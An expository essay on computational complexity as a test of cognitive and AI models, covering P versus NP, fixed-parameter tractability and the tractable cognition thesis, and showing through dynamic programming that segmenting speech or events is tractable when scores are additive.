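# Assumptions about computational feasibility in models of minds and machines

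## How a model of a capacity can be tested for computational feasibility

Cognitive scientists explain abilities such as following speech, recognising a face or planning a day's errands as computations in which the brain works out a response from information supplied by the senses or memory. Engineers who want to build a machine with the same ability start in much the same way. Both kinds of computation have to finish in reasonable time on hardware that exists, so nearly every model assumes something about what is feasible, and researchers tend to base that assumption on intuition. They can check it using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

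Many researchers believe that the brain faces too many possibilities and must narrow them down. For example, a listener who hears an unbroken stream of sound has to divide it into words, and there are many places where the boundaries could go. *Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij, 2022) collects statements of this belief from research on speech, events and memory, including one from 1999 that described the whole aim of the research as finding mechanisms that reduce the number of candidates. A researcher who accepts the belief has to explain both how listeners find good boundaries and how they first discard most of the candidates. The model therefore needs an extra component, such as acoustic cues, prior expectations or a limit on segment length, and laboratories look for evidence of it. If the belief is wrong, this component solves a problem that doesn't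 exist. Experiments may not reveal the mistake, because researchers don't design them to test an assumption they take for granted.

### What a model states and what it leaves open

A researcher has to state what the brain or machine computes before asking whether that computation is feasible. The usual vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a vision scientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* (Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2014) lists them as the computational level (which problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what steps it takes to solve it) and the implementation level (how neurons or other hardware carry out the steps).

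A dinner host, for example, has a list of acquaintances, some pairs of whom quarrel whenever they meet, and wants to leave out as few people as possible so that no quarrelling pair sits at the table. At the computational level, the input is the list of people and the list of quarrels, and the output is a smallest set of people to leave out. The algorithmic level describes how the host finds that set. One host may try every combination, while another may repeatedly strike off whoever quarrels with the most people still on the list, until no quarrelling pair remains. The second method is quick but sometimes strikes off more people than necessary, so strictly speaking it computes a different function. The implementation level covers whether the host works in the head or with pencil and paper.

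*How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) defines a computational-level model as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, without specifying the steps in between. This is useful for testing feasibility because a proof that a function has no fast algorithm covers every possible algorithm, including those not yet invented, whereas timing one program on a few inputs shows only how that program performs on those inputs.

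### How running time grows

A problem's search space is the set of all candidate answers for one input. In the dinner example, each person is either in or out, so a list of n people has 2ⁿ candidate answers. Ten people give 1,024 candidates, and a hundred give a 31-digit number of them. The table compares a method that needs n² steps with one that goes through all 2ⁿ candidates, on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

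| Size of input (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Complexity theorists use the difference between these two kinds of growth to classify problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. By the usual standard, a problem is tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it and intractable otherwise.

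A problem can have an exponentially large search space and still be tractable, so the belief about "too many possibilities" rests on an invalid inference. A pack of 52 cards can lie in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, only one of which is fully sorted, yet a child can sort it by repeatedly finding the lowest remaining card and putting it down. This method takes at most 1,326 comparisons and never inspects the other orders. Adolfi and colleagues therefore analyse the size of the search space and the hardness of the problem separately.

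### P, NP and the use of reductions

One efficient algorithm is enough to show that a problem is tractable. Showing that a problem is intractable is harder because it requires a claim about all algorithms, so theorists compare problems with each other instead.

The comparison uses two classes of yes-or-no questions. A task such as "find the smallest set" becomes a yes-or-no question when rephrased as whether a set of size k or less exists. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether everything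 in NP is also in P.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this with a reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow describes the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Such a group is called a clique, and finding cliques is a classic NP-hard problem. Fortnow notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

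The clique problem translates into the dinner problem if every pair of the n users who are not friends counts as a "quarrel". A clique of 300 is then a group of 300 with no quarrels, which exists exactly if the host can clear the list of quarrels by leaving out n − 300 people. Listing the quarrels takes about n² steps, so a fast method for the dinner problem would give a fast method for cliques. The dinner problem is therefore NP-hard too. Translating the dinner problem into the clique problem would show only that the dinner problem is no harder than cliques, and would leave open whether it is easy.

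An NP-hardness proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Nobody had publicly settled whether this is true by 3 December 2026, when Fortnow, in the same post, called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Basu and Sabin report rumours of unpublished results at AI companies, but they also say that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, one percentage point higher than a few weeks before, after models at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

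The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis caused the earlier drop in Aaronson's confidence, from 97% to 95%, and it also affects how the older literature should be read. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true, requires at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an algorithm whose running time eventually falls below every bound of that form. NP-hard still means "no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP". It does not mean "solvable only by brute force", as Isaac and colleagues wrote in 2014, or that exponential time is unavoidable, as one can read in van Rooij's lecture slides *Why cognitive scientists should care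 about computational complexity* (2018). The more careful wording in van Rooij's 2015 paper, that such problems need more than polynomial time for infinitely many inputs if P ≠ NP, remains correct.

So far, the refutation changes nothing for brains or real computers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does not differ from exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

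### Hard in general, easy when one number is small

An NP-hardness proof covers all possible inputs to a problem, so it doesn't establish which feature of an input makes it difficult. For the dinner problem, that feature is known.

Suppose a host has six possible guests, Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn. Ann quarrels with Ben, Cleo and Dan, and Dan also quarrels with Eve and Finn. In graph theory, the guests are vertices, the quarrels are edges, and a set of guests that includes at least one party to every quarrel is a vertex cover. The host wants to know whether leaving out two guests is enough to prevent every quarrel. Exhaustive search would go through 64 combinations. The host can instead start with any one quarrel, such as the one between Ann and Ben, since at least one of them must be left out. If the host leaves out Ann, only Dan's quarrels with Eve and Finn remain, and leaving out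 Dan settles both, so two is enough. If the host leaves out Ben instead, four quarrels remain and only one more guest can be left out, but no single guest is party to all four.

For each quarrel, the host chooses which of the two people to leave out, and can make at most k such choices, where k is the number of people to leave out. There are therefore at most 2ᵏ paths, however long the guest list is, and each takes polynomial time, at most roughly n² steps for n guests. For a thousand people and k = 10, the total is about a billion steps, or one second on the computer in the table. No machine could go through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

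A parameter is a feature of the input, such as k, that is measured separately from the input's total size, n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the parameter k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f is any computable function of k alone. The number of steps may still grow explosively with k, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with n. Vertex cover can be both NP-hard and fixed-parameter tractable for the size of the cover because the reduction from cliques produces inputs in which the cover is large. Wiederrecht (2026), in *Hitting Minors*, extends the pattern to a family of deletion problems that includes vertex cover, all of which have algorithms whose exponential part depends only on the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover.

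Fixed-parameter tractability has an equivalent definition that Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, consider important for psychology. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly if a polynomial-time procedure can shrink every input to a "kernel", a smaller input with the same answer whose size depends only on the parameter. In the dinner party problem, anyone who quarrels with more than k others must be left out, since keeping that person would mean leaving out all of those others. Once these people are removed and k is reduced by their number, nobody has more than k quarrels left, so k removals can settle at most k² quarrels. If more than k² remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, the host needs to look only at the people involved in the remaining quarrels. With k = 10, that means at most 100 quarrels, whether the original list had a thousand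 names or a million. In the example with six guests, the shrinking procedure alone solves the problem, because Ann and Dan have three quarrels each and k is two.

Not every parameter helps. In the clique problem, the obvious choice is the size of the group, but the exponent in the running time grows with it, and trying all groups of ten among a thousand people would take the same computer about eight million years. Theorists call the problem W[1]-hard for this parameter, meaning they believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable. That belief rests on an unproven assumption comparable to P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis would also have implied it for cliques, a consequence Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but the hypothesis no longer provides that support. No one has refuted the assumption itself, and researchers still publish W[1]-hardness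 results based on it, including Siam (2026) in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*.

### The tractable cognition thesis

These definitions bear on psychology because brains are physical systems with limited time and space. van Rooij (2003) concluded in *Tractable Cognition* that only functions that can be computed tractably describe cognitive systems, and defended this tractable cognition thesis again in a 2008 journal article. The thesis can be used to rule out intractable computational-level models. This is useful because any capacity has infinitely many wrong models, and many of them look plausible given the available observations.

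Which models pass the test depends on how "tractable" is defined. In the older version of the thesis, which van Rooij named the P-Cognition thesis, it means solvable in polynomial time. Isaac and colleagues trace the first explicit version in print to Marcello Frixione in 2001, and the underlying idea to the computer scientists Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who had independently equated practical computability with polynomial time. Programmers' experience broadly confirms that equation, and the boundary depends little on the machine. Any two realistic computing devices seem to differ in speed by at most a polynomial factor, so if an ordinary computer can't solve a problem in polynomial time, a network of neurons can't either, even if it does many things in parallel.

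The boundary is still crude. Isaac and colleagues point out that an algorithm that takes n to the power 98,466,506,514,687 steps counts as polynomial but is useless even for small inputs. Conversely, a step count of n raised to one fifth of log log n is not polynomial, but it stays below n² until n has more than nine thousand digits.

Van Rooij raised a different objection, that the polynomial standard may exclude true models. People do solve problems that are hard in general, as long as certain features of the input stay small. Under the P-Cognition thesis, a psychologist would have to reject the dinner model because vertex cover is NP-hard, even though hosts seldom face more than a handful of feuds. Van Rooij therefore proposed the FPT-Cognition thesis, which requires a cognitive capacity to be fixed-parameter tractable for one or more parameters that are small in practice. This standard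 is looser because every polynomial-time problem also meets it.

Under the relaxed requirement, a proof alone no longer settles whether a model is feasible. Someone must also show that the parameter is small in the situations where people use the capacity, and that the function f grows slowly enough. Besold and Robere regard growth on the order of 2ᵏ as acceptable for small k, but the definition permits much faster growth. In Siam's algorithm, which finds a small set of variables that make a logical formula easy to handle, f grows like 2 to the power of an exponential in k. If that exponential is simply 2ᵏ, then f is about four billion at k = 5, and at k = 6 it is so large that a computer performing a billion steps per second would need almost six centuries to take that many steps. A model with this property satisfies the thesis as stated but explains very little.

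Some critics consider complexity theory irrelevant to the brain because it studies what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a brain is finite. Besold and Robere answer that growth rates still matter for finite systems, since an intractability result indicates that there is an input size beyond which the system can no longer cope comfortably. This seems right, but it also means that a hardness proof is incomplete as an argument about people unless it comes with an estimate of realistic input sizes. Another common objection is that hardness proofs describe the worst inputs rather than typical ones. This objection is stronger against the P-Cognition thesis than against its successor, which includes the character of the inputs in its claim.

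### The same standard for AI models

Besold and Robere wrote their note in 2013 because, as far as they knew, the fixed-parameter form had not influenced artificial intelligence. Under their "Tractable AGI thesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), models of cognitive capacities in AI must also be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. They intended the thesis to help guide research decisions. A designer who finds that a model is NP-hard should look for parameters that make it tractable when they are small. If such parameters exist and stay small in the intended use, the model deserves further effort. Otherwise, the designer has a reason to give it up.

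Their argument is an analogy between computers and brains, which are both finite. The greater speed of computers does little to weaken the analogy when the number of steps grows exponentially. Van Rooij calculates that at a thousand steps per second, an algorithm with 2ⁿ steps runs for 12 days when n is 30. A machine a million times faster needs about the same time when n is 50.

Besold and Robere also see a resemblance between kernels and how people, according to experiments on problem solving, turn complicated problems into simpler equivalent ones. This comparison is more speculative, because the theorem's guarantee that a shrinking procedure exists is not evidence that human brains carry it out.

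A more serious limitation concerns how the thesis applies to systems that already work. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs and neural networks that do perfectly well on the problems people care about. A hardness proof is consistent with a network that handles its everyday inputs, because the network has not solved an NP-hard problem in general. Under the thesis, the designer has to identify the feature that those everyday inputs share.

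### From a belief to a proof and back

The first step in testing a belief about feasibility is to define the capacity as a function, specifying exactly which inputs are permitted and what output each one requires. This step requires most of the judgement. A proof applies to the function as defined, so if the definition omits something essential about the capacity, the proof is about a different problem.

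The next step is to make the belief precise, because its usual wording is too vague to be true or false. "The brain must narrow the possibilities" can mean that the number of candidates grows exponentially, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, or that a particular restriction (such as shorter segments or fewer objects) would make the problem tractable. These claims are independent. Van Rooij warns in a set of slides that we can't rely on intuition to judge whether a model scales up from the laboratory to the real world, or what would help it to do so.

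The kind of proof needed depends on the exact claim. A correct polynomial-time algorithm refutes the claim that a problem is hard. A reduction from a known NP-hard problem shows that no such algorithm exists, assuming P ≠ NP, but years of failing to find one do not. A claim about a restricted version of the problem requires either an algorithm that exploits the restriction or a proof that the problem remains hard under it.

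If the supposed difficulty turns out not to exist, any component that researchers added to deal with it loses its computational justification. The component may still be real, but researchers then need data to support it.

If the model is intractable, it cannot accurately describe what people compute over its whole range of inputs. Many researchers keep the function and add that the brain uses a heuristic, a quick method that does not always produce the specified output. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) rejects this response and proposes revising the computational-level model instead. The revision can often be modest. Van Rooij suggests that an intractable model may be an overgeneralisation, correct for the inputs that people actually handle but defined for many others as well. Restricting the inputs can then restore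 tractability, and *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, illustrates this with a model of analogy. The search for the right restriction is guided by the fact that a tractable model stays tractable when its inputs are narrowed further, so widening the inputs of an intractable model cannot make it tractable.

The revised model adds the assumption that real-life inputs respect the restriction, which can be checked by observation. Van Rooij recommends checking this outside the laboratory, then testing in the laboratory whether performance breaks down when the parameter is large. For the dinner party, the fixed-parameter model predicts that hosts will cope with a long guest list that has two troublemakers, but will struggle with a much shorter list if feuds are so widespread that many people have to stay at home.

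## Dividing a stream of speech or events into parts

Psychologists call dividing a stream of speech into words "segmentation". They use the same idea to explain how people hear phrases in music, see separate actions in a continuous movement and remember a day as a series of events. Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij (2023), in *A Computational Complexity Perspective on Segmentation as a Cognitive Subcomputation*, tested the belief that segmentation is computationally hard. Their article extends the 2022 conference paper in which they first collected statements of that belief.

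### The belief and the research it encouraged

The statements come from several fields. David Poeppel, a neuroscientist who studies language, wrote in 2003 that "it is hard for a brain, and very hard for a computer." Karl Friston and co-authors wrote in 2021 that placing boundaries at every combination of time points would be "computationally inefficient". *Structured Event Memory* (Franklin, Norman and colleagues, 2020), which models how people divide experience into events, refers to an "intractably large discrete combinatorial space of partitions". Friston and Franklin both attribute the difficulty to the number of candidate divisions.

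To reduce that number, many researchers have looked for cues in the sound itself that would mark some boundaries as likely before the listener considers any words. Others have proposed that the listener's expectations rule out most divisions in advance. Oded Ghitza suggested in 2012 that a brain rhythm of a few cycles per second parses speech into syllables, and that acoustic cues contribute to this step rather than to the later decoding. Several laboratories have measured regular timing in speech, music and brain activity, and interpret it as a sign that the brain considers only segments within a certain range of lengths.

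Adolfi and colleagues say that each of these proposals builds "to some extent" on the assumption that the problem is hard. Their proofs address only that part of the case for each proposal.

### The formal problem and its search space

The model takes a sequence of N elements, such as speech sounds, musical notes or moments in a film, and a scoring function F that assigns a positive number to every possible segment (an unbroken run of elements). The score represents how well the segment suits the next process. For speech, it might be the probability that the segment is a word. The model outputs the division of the whole sequence into non-overlapping segments with the highest total score. The results would also hold if the total score only had to be good enough.

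The number of ways to divide a sequence does grow exponentially with its length, as is commonly believed. A sequence of N elements has N − 1 gaps between neighbours, and each gap either contains a boundary or doesn't, so there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible divisions. A sentence of 40 phonemes (individual speech sounds), which is roughly ten words, has about 550 billion.

The common remedy is a limit on segment length. To see what it achieves, let c(N) be the number of divisions in which every segment has between a and b elements. The last segment must have one of the permitted lengths, and the elements before it can form any permitted division of their own, so

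c(N) = c(N − a) + c(N − a − 1) + … + c(N − b).

Suppose that for long sequences this number grows by a constant factor r with each extra element. Dividing both sides by c(N) and writing x for 1/r gives

xᵃ + xᵃ⁺¹ + … + xᵇ = 1.

When x is 0, the left side is 0. When x is 1, the left side equals the number of permitted lengths, which is at least two. Somewhere in between it must equal 1, so x is smaller than 1 and r is larger than 1. The number of divisions therefore still grows exponentially, whatever the two limits are. Adolfi and colleagues prove this with generating functions, a standard tool for counting, and they obtain the same result for a lower or an upper limit alone. (An off-by-one slip in their 2022 proof, read literally, leaves out cases such as "lengths 2 or 3 only". The corrected argument covers them.)

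If every segment must have two or three elements, the equation is x² + x³ = 1. Its solution is about 0.755, so the number of divisions grows by a factor of about 1.325 per element. The table compares this with the unlimited case and with the number of possible segments.

| Elements (N) | Divisions, no limit | Divisions, lengths 2 or 3 only | Possible segments, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 7 | 55 |
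| 20 | 524,288 | 114 | 210 |
| 40 | 550 billion | 31,572 | 820 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 670 billion | 5,050 |

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that limits on segment length leave the number of possible divisions infeasibly large. This is true as N grows, but the table shows that a strict limit can make exhaustive search practical for a single sentence. Such a strict limit is hard to justify for speech, because real words vary too much in length. English has words of one phoneme, such as "a", and many of eight or more. If the only rule is that no segment exceeds ten elements, the number of divisions grows by a factor of about 1.999 per element, compared with 2 when there is no limit.

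### Why the problem is tractable

Adolfi and colleagues prove that segmentation doesn't require going through every possible division, just as a pack of cards can be sorted without going through every order. They do this by translating segmentation into a problem on graphs.

Their translation starts from the segments instead of the divisions. A start and an end determine a segment, so there are N segments of length one, N − 1 of length two, and so on down to one of length N. This gives a polynomial total of N(N + 1)/2. The five letters "atone" contain 15 segments.

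In the segment graph, each of these segments is a vertex. Two vertices share an edge if their segments overlap, as "at" and "tone" do because both use the letter t. A valid division corresponds to a set of vertices with two properties:

- No two vertices in the set share an edge, because the segments of a division don't overlap.
- Every vertex outside the set shares an edge with one inside it, because a division covers the whole sequence and any further segment would overlap something.

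Graph theorists call this an independent dominating set. "At" and "one" form such a set, but "at" and "on" don't, because the segment "e" overlaps neither. If each vertex's weight is the negative of its segment's score, the best division is the independent dominating set with the lowest total weight.

Finding that set is NP-hard for graphs in general, but a segment graph is always an interval graph, one whose vertices stand for stretches of a line and whose edges stand for overlaps. M.-S. Chang published a polynomial-time algorithm for interval graphs in 1998. Building the segment graph requires checking every pair of segments, and the number of pairs grows as N⁴, reaching 335,790 for 40 phonemes. Both steps take polynomial time, so segmentation is tractable, and the proof uses no cues, expectations or length limits.

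The translation turns the new problem into one known to be easy, the opposite direction from a hardness proof.

### The same result by hand

A simpler method gives the same answer and shows more clearly why the problem is easy. Let best(j) be the highest total score for dividing the first j elements, with best(0) = 0, and let F(i+1..j) be the score of the segment that runs from element i + 1 to element j. Then

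best(j) = the maximum, over all i from 0 to j − 1, of best(i) + F(i+1..j).

The formula tries every possible last segment. For each one, it adds the segment's score to the best total for everything before it, which was computed in an earlier step. This approach, called dynamic programming, solves small versions of a problem first, stores the answers and builds the larger answers from them.

The example is again "atone", which a reader could divide as "a tone", "at one" or a single word. The scores are invented. In each sum, the first number is the stored best total and the second is the score of the last segment.

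| Letters so far | Possible last segments | Best total | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a: 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | a |
| at | at: 0 + 5 = 5; t: 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | at |
| ato | ato: 0 + 1 = 1; to: 3 + 5 = 8; o: 5 + 1 = 6 | 8 | a, to |
| aton | aton: 0 + 1 = 1; ton: 3 + 6 = 9; on: 5 + 5 = 10; n: 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 | at, on |
| atone | atone: 0 + 9 = 9; tone: 3 + 8 = 11; one: 5 + 7 = 12; ne: 8 + 1 = 9; e: 10 + 1 = 11 | 12 | at, one |

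The answer is "at one", with 12 points. Adding the last letter changes the best division from "at, on" to "at, one", so the method can revise a boundary without starting again. It also skips most of the complete divisions. For example, it never scores "a, t, one", because "at" already scored higher than "a, t" in the second row, and this remains true whatever follows.

The method computes one sum for each possible segment. This saves almost nothing for a sequence of five letters, which has 15 possible segments and 16 possible divisions, but a sequence of 40 phonemes has 820 possible segments and about 550 billion possible divisions.

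A length limit still makes this method faster and reduces the memory it needs. If no segment can exceed b elements, each step needs only the last b stored totals, so the work grows in proportion to N instead of N². An hour of speech at ten phonemes a second requires about 650 million sums without a limit, and about 540,000 if no word is longer than 15 phonemes. Theorists could therefore defend length limits on grounds of speed or memory, but they would have to argue that a quadratic amount of work is too much for the brain, which is a different claim from saying that the problem is intractable.

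### An old method

Computer scientists already knew all of this. Gionis and Mannila (2003), in *Finding recurrent sources in sequences*, trace the use of dynamic programming for segmentation back at least to Richard Bellman in 1961. *Fast Sequence Segmentation using Log-Linear Models* (2019) credits the same work with an exact method for finding a fixed number of segments, K, in time that grows as N²K. *Dynamic programming by polymorphic semiring algebraic shortcut fusion* (2021) presents the recursion as a standard application in statistics and signal processing.

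Researchers in other sciences have also worried that segmentation was infeasible and then found an efficient method. *Discovering Patterns in Biological Sequences by Optimal Segmentation* (2012) notes that a sequence of length N has 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible divisions, too many to search exhaustively, but that dynamic programming can find the best one because the total score is a sum over segments. In hydrology, where researchers look for abrupt changes in records such as river flow, one search method could not handle series of much more than a hundred terms in 2000. *Hidden Markov model segmentation of hydrological and enviromental time series* replaces it with dynamic programming, which can handle several hundred.

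Models of word learning also used dynamic programming. In 1999 Michael Brent published a model of word discovery called MBDP-1, short for "model-based dynamic programming". For each utterance, it finds the best division given the words it has stored so far, then updates the store. In a review published the same year, Brent described the aim of segmentation research as reducing the number of candidates. So at least some speech segmentation researchers knew how to search the space efficiently, while others, and sometimes they themselves, described its size as the main problem. The contribution of Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij was to state the problem in a form that covers speech, music and events, and to compare the result with what researchers in those fields had assumed.

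### Segmenting real sentences

A fast method may still put the boundaries in the wrong places. Adolfi, Sun and Poeppel (2025), in *Content-agnostic online segmentation as a core operation*, tested how well the method finds words using very little knowledge. (Poeppel is the neuroscientist who had called the problem hard in 2003.)

Their algorithm runs the recursion above as the input arrives. At each new phoneme, it tries every segment that could end there, attaches each to the stored best division of everything before that segment, and keeps the best result. The researchers converted each sentence of *The Little Prince*, in English (1,499 sentences, 15,604 words) and Chinese (1,577 sentences, 19,587 words), into an unbroken string of phonemes. They gave the algorithm a lexicon for each language, listing word forms with their pronunciations (70,849 entries for English and 48,826 for Chinese),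 but no information about grammar, meaning or acoustic cues.

The experiment compared several scoring rules:

- Lexicality gives credit to a segment if it is in the lexicon.
- Word frequency gives more credit to words that people use often, as measured in film and television subtitles.
- Parsimony subtracts something for every segment, which favours fewer boundaries.
- Length type frequency favours segment lengths that are common in the lexicon, where each word form counts once.
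- Length token frequency favours lengths that are common in actual use, where a word counts every time it occurs.

The measure of success was the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The rate can exceed 100% if the algorithm inserts many extra words.

Lexicality alone did poorly because it splits long words into short ones. Many long English words contain shorter words, and an additive score credits each of them. Adding word frequency made this worse, since the most frequent words tend to be short. Adding parsimony to lexicality improved performance by about 20 to 35%. The best rule in both languages combined lexicality with length type frequency, with an error rate of about 18% in English and 25% in Chinese. Length token frequency reflects the speech that people hear, but it did very badly, probably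 because short words dominate everyday use.

Adolfi, Sun and Poeppel show that parsimony doesn't break the recursion, even though it looks like a property of the whole division, because a penalty on the number of segments equals a small penalty on each one. However, their formula divides the penalty by the length of the sequence, so the stored divisions are certain to remain optimal only if that length is known from the start or the penalty per segment stays constant as the sequence grows.

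These error rates are encouraging for such a simple system, but they were measured against the word boundaries in a written text. No listeners took part, and real speech is noisier than a string of phonemes from a pronunciation dictionary. The most informative result is that a preference for typical word lengths improved accuracy more than any other rule the researchers tried, even though the search was feasible without it. Evidence that listeners are sensitive to the length of segments could therefore reflect what makes a division good rather than a need to shrink the search.

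### What the proof requires of the scores

The tractability proof depends on two assumptions about F. One is that a segment's score can be computed in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that any real difficulty may lie in evaluating segments rather than in placing boundaries, so the theorem doesn't show that event perception as a whole is feasible. For example, judging whether a stretch of film forms a meaningful event may require working out what the actors intend. If that is intractable, a fast method for placing boundaries is of little help.

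The second and decisive assumption is that the total is a sum of separate scores. The recursion works because the value of "one" at the end of "atone" doesn't depend on how the listener divided the letters before it. If a division could have any value, unrelated to the values of similar divisions, no method could do better than checking every division, because any unchecked one might be the best. Adolfi, Sun and Poeppel likewise note that an exponentially large search space allows no efficient algorithm without some structure in the scores.

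Scores can be combined in ways other than addition. Probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Minimum Segmentation for Pan-genomic Founder Reconstruction in Linear Time* (2018), which presents a method for comparing many genomes, scores a division by its worst segment, so it combines scores by taking a maximum, and a very similar recursion still works. The recursion also works if each word's score depends on the word before it, as long as the algorithm stores a separate best total for each possible last word, but the running time then grows as N³. The method requires that a small amount of information about the past be enough to judge what comes next.

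Small changes in the scoring rule can make an efficiently solvable problem hard. Hidden Markov models, which biologists use to label the regions of a genome, explain a sequence as the output of a system that moves between unobserved states. Dynamic programming can efficiently find the single most probable series of states. Nánási, Vinař and Brejová (2012), in *Sequence Annotation with HMMs*, considered rules that depend on which states produced the sequence but ignore exactly where each region begins and ends. They proved that finding the best labelling is NP-hard under three such rules, even though the rules require less detail.

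### When segments share something

The property also fails when distant segments depend on each other. Gionis and Mannila were interested in DNA sequences assembled from a few sources, each of which contributes several pieces. Their problem is to divide a sequence into k segments that come from only h different sources, where h is smaller than k and the sources are unknown. An early decision then affects what is best later in the sequence, so ordinary dynamic programming fails.

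Suppose, for example, that a sensor gives the readings 0, 4 and 10, and the task is to choose two levels and assign each reading to one of them, with the smallest total squared distance between readings and levels. The best solution puts 0 and 4 at level 2 and 10 on its own, with a boundary after the 4 and a total error of 8. The sensor then gives four 0s followed by five 7s. The best two levels for the whole series are 0 and 7, and the 4 and the 10 now share level 7, so the first boundary moves to just after the opening 0. The later readings changed the levels that the early readings had to share, and so changed the best division of the early part, whereas in the "atone" example that division stayed the best whatever came later.

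Gionis and Mannila proved that this problem is NP-hard when each element of the sequence consists of two or more numbers. In 2003 they did not know whether it is also hard for single numbers, as in the sensor example. If the levels are known in advance, dynamic programming works again. Wickrama Arachchi and Tatti found the same contrast in *Recurrent segmentation meets block models in temporal networks* (2022), which models networks whose activity changes over time, such as journeys between bicycle-hire stations. Finding the best segments is NP-hard if they must share unknown activity rates, but tractable if the rates are known or if every segment has its own.

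Their experiments also illustrate how loose the polynomial standard is. The ordinary dynamic program and a faster version of it both run in polynomial time, but with known rates, the first needed 3.7 hours to divide a record of about 34,000 bicycle journeys and the second needed 36 seconds.

A similar contrast appears when the words are unknown. The algorithm in the 2025 study had a complete lexicon, whereas an infant has to discover the words while learning to separate them. The closest formal results concern language models, which process text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. *How Hard Is Tokenisation?* splits the task into choosing a vocabulary and then dividing every string into as few tokens as possible. The second step is ordinary segmentation with every token weighted equally, so the recursion solves it.

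Choosing the vocabulary is the hard part. *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (2024) proves that it is NP-complete to find the vocabulary of a fixed size that compresses a text the most. Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard* that the problem stays NP-complete even if the text uses only two symbols, and that no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best compression unless P = NP. *How Hard Is Tokenisation?* (2026) points out that this doesn't rule out methods with a weaker guarantee. Infants don't have to find the most compact vocabulary, so the results don't prove that word learning is intractable. But they do show that learning a vocabulary can be hard even when segmenting with a known one is easy.

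### Events that recur in Franklin's model

Franklin and colleagues' sentence about an "intractably large" space is one of the clearest statements of the belief that Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij set out to test, but in context it describes a different problem.

Franklin and colleagues define event segmentation as labeling every scene with a type of event, such as washing up. The same type can return later, and the model isn't given the number of types in advance. For each type, a separate neural network learns from all its occurrences how scenes usually follow each other. A boundary appears wherever one event ends and another begins.

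This makes the number of candidates much larger. Ten scenes can be divided into consecutive segments in 512 ways, but there are 115,975 ways to sort them into types that can recur. More importantly, a segment's score depends on the rest of the sequence in two ways. First, the model gives each label a prior probability before it considers the new scene. For a known type, this prior is proportional to the number of earlier scenes with that label, plus a bonus if the type is already active. If washing up has covered 40 scenes and cooking 10, washing up is four times as probable, leaving the bonus aside. Relabelling an early scene therefore changes the scores of later ones. Second, the model learns each type from the scenes assigned to it, so its predictions for one bout of washing up depend on which earlier scenes it has labelled as washing up.

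The scores are therefore not additive in the required sense, so the tractability theorem doesn't apply. The model is more like the problem of recurrent sources, where segments share unknown properties and finding an exact solution is NP-hard. The two hardness proofs for that problem don't cover Franklin's model directly, because its prior and neural networks are different, but they make it plausible that exact inference in the model is intractable. The only reason given in the sentence is the size of the space, which isn't enough to establish intractability.

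Franklin and colleagues respond with an approximation. The model keeps only its single best labelling of the past, assigns each new scene the most probable label given that history, and never moves an earlier boundary. They justify this partly by the psychological constraint that people interpret events as they happen. That constraint alone wouldn't require the approximation, since the recursion for additive scores also works as the input arrives and can still revise earlier boundaries.

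Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024) make a more modest claim about this model's successor. In *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*, they call it "computationally expensive" to reconsider the type of event at every moment. In their basic version, every stored event type has to predict each new scene, three times per second of video. The computation grows with the number of types multiplied by the number of scenes, which is a practical burden but not exponential growth. They also built two versions that need less computation because they reconsider the event type only when the current prediction is very uncertain or turns out to be badly wrong.

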